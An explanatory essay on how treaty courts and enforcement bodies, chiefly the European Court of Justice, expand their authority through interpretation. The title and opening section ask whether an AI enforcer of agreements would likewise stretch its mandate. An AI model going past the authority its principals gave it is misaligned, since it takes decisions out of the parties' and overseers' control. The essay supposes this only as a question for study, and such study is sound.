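# How bodies that enforce agreements expand their own authority, and whether an AI enforcer would do the same

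## Incomplete agreements and the authority to interpret them

An agreement is incomplete when its text does not settle every case that later arises under it. Constitutions, most commercial contracts and treaties of any length are incomplete. The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement fills 24,000 pages, but *Trade Agreements, Incomplete Contracts and Offshoring* (Staiger, 2014) describes it as still far from a complete contract.

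When the text of an agreement leaves a case open, somebody has to decide it. Governments often give this task to an adjudicator, meaning a court, tribunal or panel that decides disputes under the agreement. The adjudicator then holds interpretive authority, the recognised power to decide what the agreement means in a way that binds the parties. Since the 1950s, several adjudicators have come to control more than the governments that created them seem to have intended. Some governments tolerated this, while others overruled the adjudicator, blocked the appointment of its judges or withdrew. An AI system with the power to detect and respond to breaches of an agreement would face the same problem, because it would have to judge what counts as a breach. Lawyers have begun to examine whether AI agents could apply the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, as in *Treaty-Following AI*.

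### Why parties leave gaps

Negotiating a detailed agreement takes money, time and concessions. Staiger's lectures present a model he built with Henrik Horn and Giovanni Maggi, in which the cost of an agreement rises with every policy it constrains and every circumstance it mentions. Negotiators stop adding clauses when the next one would cost more than it is worth. They reach that point early in trade agreements, because a government that has promised to cut a tariff can still protect its producers with a subsidy or another tax on foreign goods, and governments would never sign a treaty that covered every such measure in every economic condition.

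Some agreements have gaps because the parties cannot foresee the future. In *International Agreements on Product Standards*, Battigalli and Maggi study agreements that cannot set standards for products not yet invented, and they treat arbitration as one possible remedy.

Other gaps are deliberate. Negotiators who cannot agree on a numerical threshold may still accept a vague term, such as "substantial" injury to an industry. Gennaioli and Ponzetto's *Optimally Vague Contracts and the Law* finds that the best contract contains vague clauses even when courts are very imperfect and some judges are biased. Later parties also benefit, because each dispute over a vague clause creates a precedent that makes the next contract more complete. The result applies only partly to treaties, because the model concerns a principal who hires an agent, and a treaty among a few governments produces far fewer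 disputes to learn from.

The parties could negotiate again whenever a case arose that their agreement left open, but they would find it harder to agree than at the start, because once a dispute exists, each government knows which answer suits it. In *Nature or Nurture*, Alter and Helfer (2010) cite the incompleteness of agreements as a key reason why states delegate authority to international adjudicators.

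### The rules of interpretation

An adjudicator must follow rules when it fills gaps in a treaty. The general rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which governments adopted in 1969 and which has 119 parties by the United Nations count. Article 31 requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes and any related agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, later practice that establishes such an agreement, and other relevant rules of international law. Under Article 32, the interpreter may use the negotiating records only to confirm a reading, or to find one where Article 31 leaves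 the meaning obscure or produces an absurd result.

These elements have no fixed ranking. The United Nations International Law Commission, whose jurists drafted the articles, wrote in its 1966 commentary that an interpreter throws them all "into the crucible". The Commission agreed unanimously that interpretation starts from the text. It also held that when the parties agree on a treaty's meaning after signing it, their agreement is an authentic interpretation, which an adjudicator must read into the treaty.

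An older principle, the principle of effectiveness, tells an interpreter to prefer a reading that gives a clause some effect over one that gives it none. The Commission did not give it a separate article because it thought that good faith and attention to purpose already covered it, and feared that a separate article would encourage people to stretch treaties illegitimately. It pointed to a 1950 opinion in which the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court, refused to use the principle against the letter and spirit of a treaty because that would revise the treaty rather than interpret it.

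A hypothetical treaty shows how far these rules go. Two states share a lake and agree that "neither party shall operate fishing boats longer than twelve metres on the lake." The preamble states that the aim is to preserve the fish stocks, and a joint commission decides disputes. Ten years later, one state anchors a forty-metre platform on the lake and hangs automatic nets from it. In ordinary speech a boat is something that travels, so the platform is lawful under the text. But it takes more fish than any boat the clause forbids, so it is unlawful if the treaty is read according to its purpose. Article 31 requires the commission to consider both text and purpose but does not specify how much weight each gets. Other evidence might decide the case, such as both states having registered moored barges as boats for years, or the negotiators having discussed platforms and dropped the subject.

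Now the other state builds 11.9-metre boats with engines and winches strong enough to land as much as the old twenty-metre boats did. The agreement's purpose counts as heavily against these boats as against the platform, but the text allows them because they are shorter than twelve metres. A ruling against them would replace the length limit the parties chose with a catch limit they did not choose.

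### Telling gap-filling from expansion

People who complain that a court has exceeded its role often fail to distinguish between four events, which the following examples from the lake treaty illustrate.

| Event | Example on the lake | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling | The commission decides whether the moored platform is a "boat" | The commission, in a case that the text leaves open |
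| Expansionist lawmaking | The commission bans the 11.9-metre boats and announces that it will cap the catch from now on | The commission, at the expense of the states' discretion |
| Delegation of new powers | The two states agree that the commission shall set yearly quotas | The parties |
| Plain excess of power | The commission orders one state to change its income tax | The commission, with no arguable reading of the treaty behind it |

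The term "expansionist lawmaking" comes from Alter and Helfer, who define it as an international court announcing new duties or limits that are "not found in treaty texts", that the drafters did not intend, and that leave states with less discretion than before. Typically the court also asserts its own authority to interpret the enlarged law. A court can do this without ruling against anybody, by announcing a new doctrine and then finding that the government before it has complied. Alter and Helfer regard the fear of runaway judges as more rhetoric than reality, because most judicial lawmaking fills gaps. Their evidence includes an Andean court that was modeled on the European Court of Justice and mostly kept to filling gaps.

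Mandate expansion is growth in the subjects, persons or measures that a body controls, beyond what the parties gave it. It has occurred if the body controls something after a decision that it did not control before, and the parties did not add that item by a procedure that the treaty provides. A lake commission controls something new if it caps the catch, but not if it rules on the platform, because either ruling leaves it in control of only large fishing craft.

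The test's weak point is its baseline, because what the parties "gave" is itself a matter of interpretation, and the body whose mandate is in doubt may be the one that interprets it. The drafters' intentions do not always help, because drafters disagree and, as the Commission warned, records of negotiations are often incomplete or misleading. The test therefore works well for the cases at either end of the table and less well for those in the middle, where most real disputes fall.

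### Implied powers: the 1949 opinion

In September 1948 assassins in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the United Nations mediator in Palestine. That December the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring an international claim against a state responsible for such an injury, first for the damage to the UN and second for the damage to the victim or the victim's heirs. The UN Charter did not settle either part of the question.

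In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice inferred the organisation's powers from its functions. It reasoned that the members had given the organisation tasks it could not carry out if every claim needed the joint action of fifty-eight foreign ministries, so they must also have given it the capacity to bring claims. Claims for damage to the victim needed a further argument, because the Court accepted that the Charter does not expressly allow the organisation to claim on an agent's behalf. The Court held that an organisation also has powers "by necessary implication" if they are essential to the performance of its duties. Agents go on dangerous missions, and an agent's home state may have no ground for a claim or no wish to bring one. An agent who depends on that state for protection is also no longer independent of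 it. The Court therefore inferred that the organisation must be able to protect its agents itself.

The judges were unanimous about damage to the organisation and split eleven to four about damage to the victim. Judge Green Hackworth, one of the four, accepted implied powers only where they are necessary to a power that the Charter expressly grants. His test keeps the list of powers close to the text, whereas implying powers from a purpose lets the list grow as far as someone's view of what the purpose requires. *Jural Personality of the United Nations*, an editorial comment published at the time in the *American Journal of International Law*, observed that the Court had gone beyond the Charter's articles on legal capacity, above all in allowing claims against governments outside the organisation. On this point the Court was unanimous, reasoning that fifty states, the vast majority of the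 international community, could create a legal person that even non-members had to recognise.

By the test above, the claim for the organisation's own losses is close to ordinary gap-filling. The claim on behalf of victims is a new item on the list, and the judges disagreed about whether the parties had put it there. It is still a mild case, because the Court enlarged another body's powers rather than its own, and did so at the request of the General Assembly, which later in 1949 authorised the Secretary-General to bring such claims. It would be less mild if a court applied the same reasoning to its own founding treaty with no request from the parties.

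### A power added by vote: chemical weapons in 2018

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the 1993 treaty that bans these weapons. Its Fact-Finding Mission in Syria could establish that an attack had taken place but did not name the attacker. From 2015, a joint mechanism with the United Nations named those responsible. The mechanism's mandate lapsed in 2017, and Russian vetoes in the Security Council stopped attempts to replace it. The OPCW's director-general said this left a "major gap", according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*.

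In June 2018 the treaty's members filled the gap themselves at a special session. Their decision, the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), instructs the organisation's secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. It also lets the director-general offer experts for the same purpose to any member investigating an attack on its territory. As the legal basis, the members cited articles that allow their conference to take decisions on any matter within the treaty's scope and require it to act to promote the treaty's object and purpose.

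McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, a chapter in a 2019 arms control yearbook, records the vote as 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions. Russia argued that attribution falls under the Security Council's coercive powers. Iran argued that the treaty gives the secretariat no right to assign responsibility, and opponents generally held that such a power needed a formal amendment. The choice of procedure decided the outcome. A decision of substance needs two thirds of the members who vote for or against, and this one received 77 per cent (82 of 106). An amendment would have failed, because a single vote against is enough to block one and 24 members voted against.

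The secretariat's powers grew, but the conference enlarged them, not a judge or official. This is therefore delegation rather than expansionist lawmaking, provided that the conference could grant the power by an ordinary decision. The outvoted states believed that only all the members together could do so, and to them the result was hard to distinguish from a body helping itself to new powers. They next resisted through the budget. McLeish describes how the draft for 2019, which included money for the new task, failed in the executive council but passed in the full conference by 99 votes to 27. The new investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017, and the executive council relied on that finding when it condemned Syria's conduct, as HSToday reported.

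### Who decides where the mandate ends

When a dispute over a mandate raises the question of whether a body may hear the case at all, the body itself usually decides. Lawyers call this *compétence de la compétence*, jurisdiction over one's own jurisdiction. The statute of the International Court of Justice expressly provides for it, and in the *Nottebohm* case of 1953 the Court held that international tribunals have this power unless the parties agree otherwise. Without it, a state could end any case against it simply by denying jurisdiction. But the power also lets the adjudicator set the limits of its own authority. On the lake, the joint commission would decide whether "on the lake" includes the mouth of the river.

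The worry that interpreters can take over lawmaking is much older than international courts. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that all laws need interpretation and that the sovereign must therefore appoint the interpreters. Otherwise a crafty interpreter can give the law a meaning contrary to the sovereign's, and so "the interpreter becomes the legislator". Benjamin Hoadly, the Bishop of Bangor, went further in a sermon before King George I in 1717. He said that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is the true lawgiver, rather than the person who first wrote or spoke it. Hoadly was criticizing the clergy, and he argued that a church that claimed the final say on the meaning of Christ's laws had put itself in Christ's place.

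The argument depends on the word "absolute". An interpreter's ruling becomes law in practice only if other people act on it, and treaty courts have no police. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), compared a court to the scorer in a game. The scorer's rulings are final, but that doesn't make the rule of the game "whatever the scorer says", because players and spectators can see when a ruling departs from the rule. If that happens often enough, the players either stop accepting the rulings or end up playing a different game. An adjudicator with the final say can therefore depart from the rules somewhat, but only as far as those who must obey will tolerate.

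The need for cooperation most limits a body that can only publish a judgment and wait for the parties to obey. An enforcer, a body that can itself impose consequences for a breach, needs less cooperation from the party it rules against, but it still needs people and resources to carry out its measures.

### A model of how much to delegate

Governments know most of this when they write an agreement, and they can choose how precise to make the text and what the adjudicator may do with it. Maggi and Staiger (2011) treat these choices as a single design problem in *The Role of Dispute Settlement Procedures in International Trade Agreements*.

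The model has an importing government that chooses between free trade and protection in one industry. Protection always benefits the importer and always harms the exporter. In some circumstances the benefit exceeds the harm, so the two governments, if they could plan for every case, would agree to allow protection there and forbid it elsewhere. The relevant circumstances are observable when they occur but too costly to describe in advance. The governments can write one of three texts:

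- a silent text, which leaves the importer free;
- a rigid text, which demands free trade always;
- a vague text, which allows protection if, say, there is "substantial injury". Such a phrase is clearly true in some extreme cases, clearly false in others, and undefined in between.

The parties to an agreement can tell the court to enforce only clear obligations, or they can give it a wider role: filling gaps where the text is silent, interpreting it where it is vague, or granting exceptions where it is rigid.

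Staiger assumes a court that acts only within its mandate and tries to choose the policy that gives the two governments the highest joint payoff, as they would have done themselves. The court's information about that payoff is noisy but unbiased, so it sometimes picks the wrong policy. Its rulings take effect automatically, and going to court costs both governments something.

Accuracy matters because it determines whether a government tries its luck. Take a case in which free trade is the better policy, protection is worth 10 to the importer, and defending a complaint costs 1. If the court would wrongly allow protection 5 per cent of the time, the gamble is worth 0.5 to the importer, less than the cost of defending it, so the importer keeps its market open and no dispute arises. At an error rate of 20 per cent the gamble is worth 2, and the importer protects its industry and waits for the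 complaint. In general it gambles when

$$\text{probability of a wrong ruling} > \frac{\text{cost of defence}}{\text{gain from protection}}$$

An exporter reasons in the same way when protection is the better policy and it hopes to force free trade through a mistaken ruling.

The best design depends on how accurate the court is. If it is accurate enough, the threat of a ruling keeps both governments honest in every circumstance, so they can leave the text silent, let the court fill the gaps and still reach the ideal outcome, even though the court is fallible and expensive to use. With a moderately accurate court, they do best with a vague text that the court interprets, because the text is clear about extreme cases and the court's mistakes affect only the cases in between. With an inaccurate court, they should write a vague or rigid text and forbid the court to add anything. It is never best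 to let the court modify an obligation that the text states clearly, however accurate the court is. The case for leaving the text silent looks less secure than the other results, because *The Effects of Dispute Settlement on the Trade Agreements* (Meng, 2014) lets circumstances and trade policies vary continuously and finds that a vague text is always better than an empty one.

In the model, disputes become more frequent as the court becomes less accurate, so heavy use is not a reliable sign of good performance, as Maggi (2011) points out in *Trade Agreements as Incomplete Contracts*. A high success rate for complainants does not prove bias either. Complainants have won 88 per cent of WTO cases, but Staiger shows that an unbiased court could produce such a figure if complaining is more burdensome for a government than defending, because most of the cases that reach the court then involve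 importers trying to get away with protection. Binding precedent prevents repeat disputes, but it makes the current dispute matter more and so provokes more filings now. In the model, it tends to help only when the court is inaccurate or governments care little about the future.

Maggi and Staiger (2018), in *Trade Disputes and Settlement*, later let governments settle before a ruling or bargain over it afterwards, which is closer to what they do. The 2011 model's assumption that the court stays within its mandate and wants what the parties want matters more here. Such a court cannot expand its mandate, so the model explains why sensible governments give a court discretion but not what happens to that discretion afterwards. In the model, the court that reads the facts best should also get the widest discretion. If that court had aims of its own, it would have the most room to pursue them.

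## Direct effect and supremacy: how the European Court of Justice brought treaty rules into national law

The European Court of Justice in Luxembourg started with far less power than it has today. In 1957 Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community, and gave the Community the court they already shared for coal and steel. A dispute over a state's obligations could reach the Court by two main routes. Under Articles 169 and 170, the Commission (the Community's executive) or another member state could sue a government for breaking the treaty, but the Court could not fine the loser. Under Article 177, a national court could send the Court a question about the treaty's meaning that came up during a case, and a court of last instance had to do so. Lawyers call such a question a preliminary reference.

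Private persons could not sue a government at the European Court of Justice. *Revolutionizing European law* (Rasmussen, 2014), a history based on government and Commission archives, shows that the treaty's drafters excluded them because governments did not want anyone to get around ministers' hard-won compromises. The drafters also rejected a proposal to give the Court the exclusive power to interpret the treaty in every national case where it was relevant. Two rulings, in 1963 and 1964, gave private persons and national judges a much larger part in enforcing the treaty, although no government had voted for the change.

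### A customs duty on resin: Van Gend en Loos

The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963) concerned the duty on a small import. In September 1960 the Dutch transport company Van Gend en Loos imported ureaformaldehyde, a resin used mostly as glue, into the Netherlands from West Germany. Dutch customs charged a duty of 8 per cent. The company objected that the rate had been 3 per cent when the treaty entered into force on 1 January 1958, and that Article 12 of the treaty barred member states from increasing the duties they already applied to each other's goods.

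The Dutch government had adopted a new list of tariff headings with Belgium and Luxembourg, without openly raising any rate, and the resin now fell under a heading with a higher duty. The customs authorities replied that the old list had treated the resin as glue, taxed at 10 per cent, so the duty had fallen. The dispute reached the Tariefcommissie, the Amsterdam tribunal that gave final rulings on customs, which sent two questions to the European Court of Justice in August 1962. It asked whether private persons could claim rights under Article 12 that national courts must protect, and whether the 8 per cent duty was an unlawful increase.

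Three governments submitted observations, all opposing the company. Belgium and the Netherlands argued that the Court should not answer. They said that Dutch constitutional law determined what rights a treaty gave a Dutch importer in a Dutch court, and that only the Commission or another government could bring a complaint that a state had broken the treaty. On the substance, the three governments read Article 12 as a promise between states. The German government added that a German customs law contrary to Article 12 would still be valid in Germany. The Dutch government warned that private claims would create so much legal uncertainty that states might become less willing to cooperate.

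The Commission took the opposite side. It considered Article 12 clear and complete enough for a judge to apply, and argued that national courts must apply such rules even against later national laws. But it did not support the company on the facts, because it believed the duty in force in 1958 was 10 per cent.

Karl Roemer, the Advocate General (an officer who gives the judges a public opinion before they decide), advised them to hold that Article 12 bound only the states. According to Rasmussen, Roemer argued that many articles of the treaty expressly addressed governments. He also argued that the six member states' constitutions ranked treaties differently, so private claims would succeed in some countries and fail in others, leaving firms less certain of their legal position on tariffs than before.

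The judges rejected this advice on 5 February 1963. They announced that they would consider "the spirit, the general scheme and the wording" of the treaty, and reasoned as follows:

1. The treaty's objective is a common market, and the working of that market directly concerns private traders. The treaty is therefore more than a set of mutual obligations between governments.
2. The preamble refers to peoples as well as governments, the Community's institutions exercise sovereign powers that affect citizens, and citizens take part through a parliament and an advisory committee.
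3. Article 177 exists to make national courts interpret the treaty uniformly, so the states must have accepted that their nationals can rely on the treaty in those courts.
4. The Community is therefore a "new legal order of international law" whose subjects include private persons. They can acquire rights from clear obligations that the treaty places on others, even where it does not expressly grant them any.
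5. Article 12 is well suited to creating such rights. It is an unconditional prohibition, and a judge can apply it without waiting for national legislation.
6. The Commission's power to sue does not exclude private claims. Its action might come too late, and individuals who watch over their own rights add an effective form of supervision.

On the second question, the Court held that the Dutch tribunal should compare the new duty with the one customs officers had actually applied on 1 January 1958, and that moving a product to a tariff heading with a higher duty could count as an increase. It left the tribunal to determine the old duty.

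Direct effect is the doctrine that private persons can rely on a treaty rule in national courts. Rasmussen reports that the Court adopted it by only four votes to three, with the Court's president in the minority. Two of the four, Robert Lecourt and Alberto Trabucchi, had joined the Court only in the spring of 1962, and each persuaded one colleague to join them. The evidence for this is thin, because the Court kept its archive closed to historians. Trabucchi's memorandum is the only surviving document from the deliberations, and the account of who persuaded whom seems to come from an interview that a judge's former assistant gave in 2008.

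The ruling let many more people enforce the Netherlands' obligations to the other states, though the obligations themselves stayed the same. An importer could now raise the treaty in an ordinary dispute over a customs bill, without having to persuade the Commission or a foreign government to sue. If the importer won, a Dutch tribunal ordered the government to comply, and a Dutch ministry could not ignore that order as easily as a declaration from the Court in Luxembourg. The Court gained a supply of cases that governments did not control, and national judges became enforcers of the treaty.

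### An electricity bill: Costa v ENEL

The 1963 ruling did not say what a judge should do when a treaty rule conflicts with a national statute. If Trabucchi's memorandum fairly reflects the majority's thinking, the omission was tactical. He expected constitutional trouble in Italy and Germany and advised his colleagues to leave the matter to national law for the moment.

The question came up again within a year. Italy nationalised its electricity industry in December 1962 and transferred the assets to a public body, ENEL. Flaminio Costa, who held shares in one of the nationalised companies, disputed an electricity bill and argued before a minor judge in Milan that the nationalisation law broke four articles of the treaty. He asked the judge to consult both the Italian Constitutional Court and the European Court of Justice, and the judge agreed, according to the Advocate General's opinion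 reproduced by Lexploria.

The Italian Constitutional Court ruled first, holding in March 1964 that the treaty had entered Italian law through an ordinary statute, so a later statute could override it. The Italian government then told the European Court of Justice that the reference was "absolutely inadmissible", arguing that a judge who has to apply an Italian law does not need an interpretation of the treaty.

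In *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Costa v ENEL, Case 6/64* (1964), the European Court of Justice set out the doctrine of supremacy, under which treaty law prevails over conflicting national law. The court argued that the treaty, unlike ordinary treaties, had created its own legal system, which had become part of the law of every member state. It said the states had limited their own sovereignty, though only in certain fields, by setting up a Community of unlimited duration with real powers.

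The court also made a more practical argument about what would happen if later national statutes could override the treaty. The treaty's force would vary from country to country, which would endanger its objectives and produce the discrimination by nationality that it prohibits. Obligations that the states had accepted unconditionally would last only until a parliament changed its mind. States would not need the treaty's special procedures for asking permission to depart from a rule, because an ordinary law would be enough. Finally, Article 189 makes Community regulations (general rules adopted by the institutions) binding and "directly applicable in all Member States", and the judges thought this would be meaningless if one state could cancel a regulation by statute. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because Costa relied on articles of the treaty, not on regulations.

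All this appears in the part of the judgment that deals with the Italian government's procedural objection. Costa gained very little from the Court's rulings on the four treaty articles he relied on. The Court held that one article gave private persons no rights and that another gave them none relevant to his case. A third did give them rights, but a state complied with it as long as it treated foreigners no worse than its own nationals. The fourth prohibited new commercial monopolies only if they discriminated in trade between member states, and the Court left the Milan judge to decide whether electricity was a product that could be traded between them. The Court did not find that the Italian law broke the treaty, and it stated that it had no jurisdiction in such a procedure to decide whether a national law was valid.

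The Italian government thus lost the argument about supremacy but received no order that it could disobey. The case fits Alter and Helfer's description of expansionist lawmaking well. Sixty years later, *Costa v Enel judgment* (Mańko, 2024), a paper for the European Parliament's research service, described supremacy, direct effect and the binding force of the Court's rulings as part of the constitutional core of European law.

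### What the later rulings added

In *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft* (1970), a German company argued that the Community's system of export licences violated its right to do business under the German constitution. The Court extended supremacy to national constitutions, ruling that no national law could determine whether a Community measure was valid. To avoid leaving rights unprotected, it declared that fundamental rights were among the general principles of Community law, which the Court itself would protect, according to the CJEU's *Fundamental Cases at the Court of Justice*. Because the treaty had no list of rights, the Court gained the power to review Community measures against standards it would have to develop case by case. In this case, it found the licence system lawful.

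A few months later, in 1971, the Court applied similar reasoning to foreign relations. In the ERTA case, named after a European agreement on the working hours of lorry crews, the member states wanted to negotiate the agreement themselves, and the Commission thought the Community should do it. The treaty expressly allowed the Community to make agreements with outsiders on trade and a few other subjects, but not on transport. The Court held that a power to act abroad can follow from a power to make rules at home, and that once the Community has adopted common rules, the states may no longer make agreements with outsiders that affect them. This resembles the implied powers that the International Court of Justice gave the United Nations in 1949, but it also took a power away from the members. The Commission still lost the case, because the negotiations had begun under the older arrangements.

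*Van Duyn* (1974) extended direct effect to directives, which are Community laws that oblige states to reach a result but let them choose the means. Britain had refused entry to a Dutch woman who was coming to work for the Church of Scientology. The Court let her rely on a directive that limited the grounds for excluding foreigners, even though directives are instructions to governments, but it accepted that Britain could still exclude her. CVCE's *The supremacy and direct effect of EU law*, a collection of case summaries, describes this use of directives as a step beyond the treaty articles. The step mattered because the Community relied heavily on directives to legislate.

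In *Simmenthal* (1978), the European Court of Justice held that every national judge, however junior, must immediately set aside a statute that conflicts with Community law, whether the statute came before or after the Community rule. The Italian Constitutional Court had accepted that Community law should prevail, but insisted that only it could remove a conflicting statute. An importer of French beef had been charged for health inspections at the Italian border and did not want to wait for that court to act. The ruling allowed local judges, who had no power to strike down laws under the Italian constitution, to refuse to apply those that conflicted with Community law.

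None of this helped people when a state failed to pass the laws that a directive required and the directive was too vague for a judge to apply on its own. The workers in *Francovich* (1991) faced this problem when their employer went bankrupt and they lost their wages, because Italy had not set up the wage guarantee that a directive required. The Court held that individuals can claim damages from a state for harm caused by its breach of Community law, including a failure to act, although no article of the treaty provided for such claims.

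In 2003 the Court extended this liability to the errors of national courts of last instance. Two judgments of September 2026 considered whether a state is liable when a national court refuses to make a preliminary reference. The CJEU's *Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026) describes a Romanian farmer who claimed aid for 264.71 hectares, of which the authorities accepted only 180.62. The Court held that the appeal court's refusal to refer creates liability only if the state also broke a rule meant to give individuals rights, and that the rules on measuring farmland were not meant to do so. In the other case, former employees of a Portuguese airline, Air Atlantis, sued over a 2009 decision of Portugal's supreme court. The Court pointed to factors suggesting that the breach was serious enough for damages, but left the decision to the court in Lisbon.

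The Court has also refused to extend direct effect in some cases. In *Faccini Dori* (1994), it held that when a state has failed to carry out a directive, a person cannot use that directive to bring a claim against another private person.

### Gap-filling or new law?

Apart from its provision on regulations, the treaty has no article on whether private persons can rely on its rules in national courts. It also has no article on what happens when it conflicts with a national statute. Disagreement about these rulings is largely over whether the omission was a gap or a decision to leave these questions to each state.

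Those who think the Court was filling a gap in the treaty can point to Article 177, which shows that the drafters expected national courts to face questions about the treaty in real cases. Most such cases involve private persons. Direct effect was not new to the member states either. Rasmussen cites research showing that their courts routinely applied international treaties, and he accepts that Article 12 was precise enough to be applied this way. In November 1962, while Van Gend en Loos was still pending, Italy's highest administrative court used another article of the treaty to annul a decision of two ministries. David Edward, a former judge of the Court, traced most of the doctrine to the Court's earlier rulings, and the legal scholar Joseph Weiler argued that the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation could have produced the same result.

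Defenders of supremacy argue that a promise is worth little if one side can withdraw it by statute. International law has long accepted part of this argument. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties forbids a state to use its internal law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. But that rule concerns what a state owes other states. A government can satisfy it by changing its law or paying compensation, and the rule does not require a judge in Milan to disregard an act of the Italian parliament.

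The case that the Court made new law starts from the same articles. Article 189 makes regulations directly applicable, which may imply that the drafters did not intend the same for everything else. Article 177 makes sense without the Court's doctrine, because a national court would need help interpreting the treaty whenever its own constitution required it to apply treaties, as the Dutch constitution did. National constitutions also already had rules for conflicts between treaties and statutes. The Dutch constitution gave priority to treaties that judges could apply directly, while in Italy and Germany a later statute could prevail. Since the six member states had their own rules, it is not obvious that they left the question to the Court.

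The governments' objections in Van Gend en Loos are weaker evidence of what the parties had meant than they seem, because the governments had interests at stake. Belgium and the Netherlands were defending their own tariff. A year earlier, Germany had argued that the treaty's article on cartels had direct effect, which suited German firms because they were already subject to a similar law. Rasmussen found no document that settles what the negotiators intended for Article 12, and he thinks they probably did not consider national courts at all. He has stronger evidence for his conclusion that the judgment was a revolution, because it relies on the rejected drafts and on the use of preliminary references to police governments, for which the drafters had provided a different procedure.

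Giving direct effect to Article 12 alone was close to gap-filling, because the treaty already imposed the duty in clear text and some national courts would have applied it anyway. The Court took a larger step when it claimed that it, rather than each constitution, decides which treaty rules have direct effect. Supremacy over later statutes and constitutions, exclusive powers in foreign relations, and damages against states each gave the Court control over something the member states had controlled before. They therefore count as mandate expansion, however useful they were to the common market.

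The member states have since endorsed part of the Court's doctrine. In 2004 their governments signed a constitutional treaty with an article on supremacy, but French and Dutch voters rejected it. When the governments drew up the Treaty of Lisbon in 2007, they moved the principle into a declaration that refers to the Court's case law. EUR-Lex's summary *Precedence of European law* still describes supremacy as a cornerstone of EU law that the treaty does not include.

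### How national courts accepted the doctrines

The Court's judgments had little effect unless national judges followed them, and the highest national courts took between nine and twenty-five years to do so. None of the three largest founding states accepted the Court's reasoning in full.

The Italian Constitutional Court gave way in stages. In 1973 it accepted that Community law applied directly in Italy, reasoning that the Italian constitution permits limits on sovereignty, but it made an exception for any Community law that would violate the constitution's fundamental principles or inalienable human rights. It did not allow ordinary judges to set conflicting statutes aside themselves until 1984, six years after *Simmenthal*.

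The company that had lost *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft* continued its case in Germany. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1974 that it would go on testing Community law against German basic rights so long as (*solange*) the Community had no comparable catalogue of rights. Like the judges in Luxembourg, it claimed the power to review the licence rules but found them acceptable and struck nothing down. In a second *Solange* ruling, in 1986, it decided that the European Court of Justice now protected rights well enough, and it suspended its review so long as that remained true. The European Court had developed its case law on rights in the meantime, perhaps partly because of the German threat. In 1993 the German judges said they would also check whether Community institutions stayed within the powers that the states had given them.

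France's highest civil and criminal court accepted in 1975 that European law overrides later French statutes. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, did not accept this until the *Nicolo* case of October 1989. Rasmussen notes that even then it relied on the French constitution rather than on the special nature of European law. A court that applies European law because its own constitution permits it can also decide how far that permission extends.

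These dates support Rasmussen's main finding, that the 1963 judgment had its full effects only after the Single European Act of 1986, in which the member states committed themselves to completing a single market. Until the mid-1970s, national courts referred few cases to the European Court, and most national administrations could ignore or contain the new system. Tariffs between the members had disappeared by the late 1960s, but national standards, taxes and other restrictions still divided their markets. After 1986, governments wanted more liberalisation and less protection. The French government was also asking its partners for a monetary union, and could hardly justify French courts ignoring European law.

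The Single European Act cannot fully explain why national courts accepted the Court's doctrines, because the French civil court did so in 1975 and the Italian court in 1984, before the Act. Rasmussen describes national courts cooperating gradually more during the 1970s and 1980s, and he regards how far they cooperated after 1990 as unclear. His evidence is stronger on what governments thought than on what thousands of lower courts did, but it is enough to show that the member states did not simply begin to follow a new legal order once the Court declared one in 1963. Why governments did not reverse the doctrines during those years is a separate question, and the answer depends mostly on how hard the treaty was to change.

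### Open conflict since 2020

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court first acted on its 1993 reservation on 5 May 2020, in a case about a European Central Bank programme to buy government bonds. The European Court of Justice had upheld the programme in 2018. By seven votes to one, the German judges declared that ruling *ultra vires*, meaning outside the powers that the member states had conferred. They found the European court's reasoning on proportionality incomprehensible, and they barred the German central bank from taking part in the programme after three months unless the European Central Bank showed that it had weighed the economic side effects.

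The confrontation ended quietly. The bank supplied documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany in June 2021 and closed them in December, after the government formally affirmed the primacy of EU law. The government could not promise that its independent constitutional court would never do the same again.

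The Polish conflict went further than the German one, because the Polish judges rejected a whole line of case law rather than one ruling about one programme. From 2018 the European Court of Justice had been ruling on changes to the Polish judiciary, and it had told national courts that they could examine whether judges had been lawfully appointed. In July and October 2021 the Polish Constitutional Tribunal declared provisions of the EU treaties, as the Court interpreted them, incompatible with the Polish constitution. It also rejected the Court's interim orders on the organisation of Polish courts.

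The Court replied on 18 December 2025, after the Commission had sued Poland. According to the CJEU's *Rule of law* (2025), national courts cannot decide for themselves where the Union's powers end, because that is a question of EU law that only the EU courts can answer with binding force. A national court that doubts whether a measure or a ruling of the Court stays within those powers may raise its doubts only through a preliminary reference. A state also cannot invoke its constitutional identity to escape the Union's founding values, such as the rule of law. Wahl (2026) observes in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence* that this closes both of the legal routes by which constitutional courts have tried to limit supremacy. The Court's reasoning applies equally to Germany.

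The International Court of Justice upheld a court's power to decide its own jurisdiction in *Nottebohm*, but here two courts claim that power over the same boundary. The European judges rely on the treaties, while the national judges rely on the constitutions under which their states joined them, and no third court can decide between them. In a statement quoted by Brussels Signal's *EU's top court rules that Polish constitutional court is illegitimate* (2025), the Polish tribunal dismissed the judgment as resting on the false premise that European law has primacy over Polish law. A former prime minister from the Law and Justice party called it a "usurpation", according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025).

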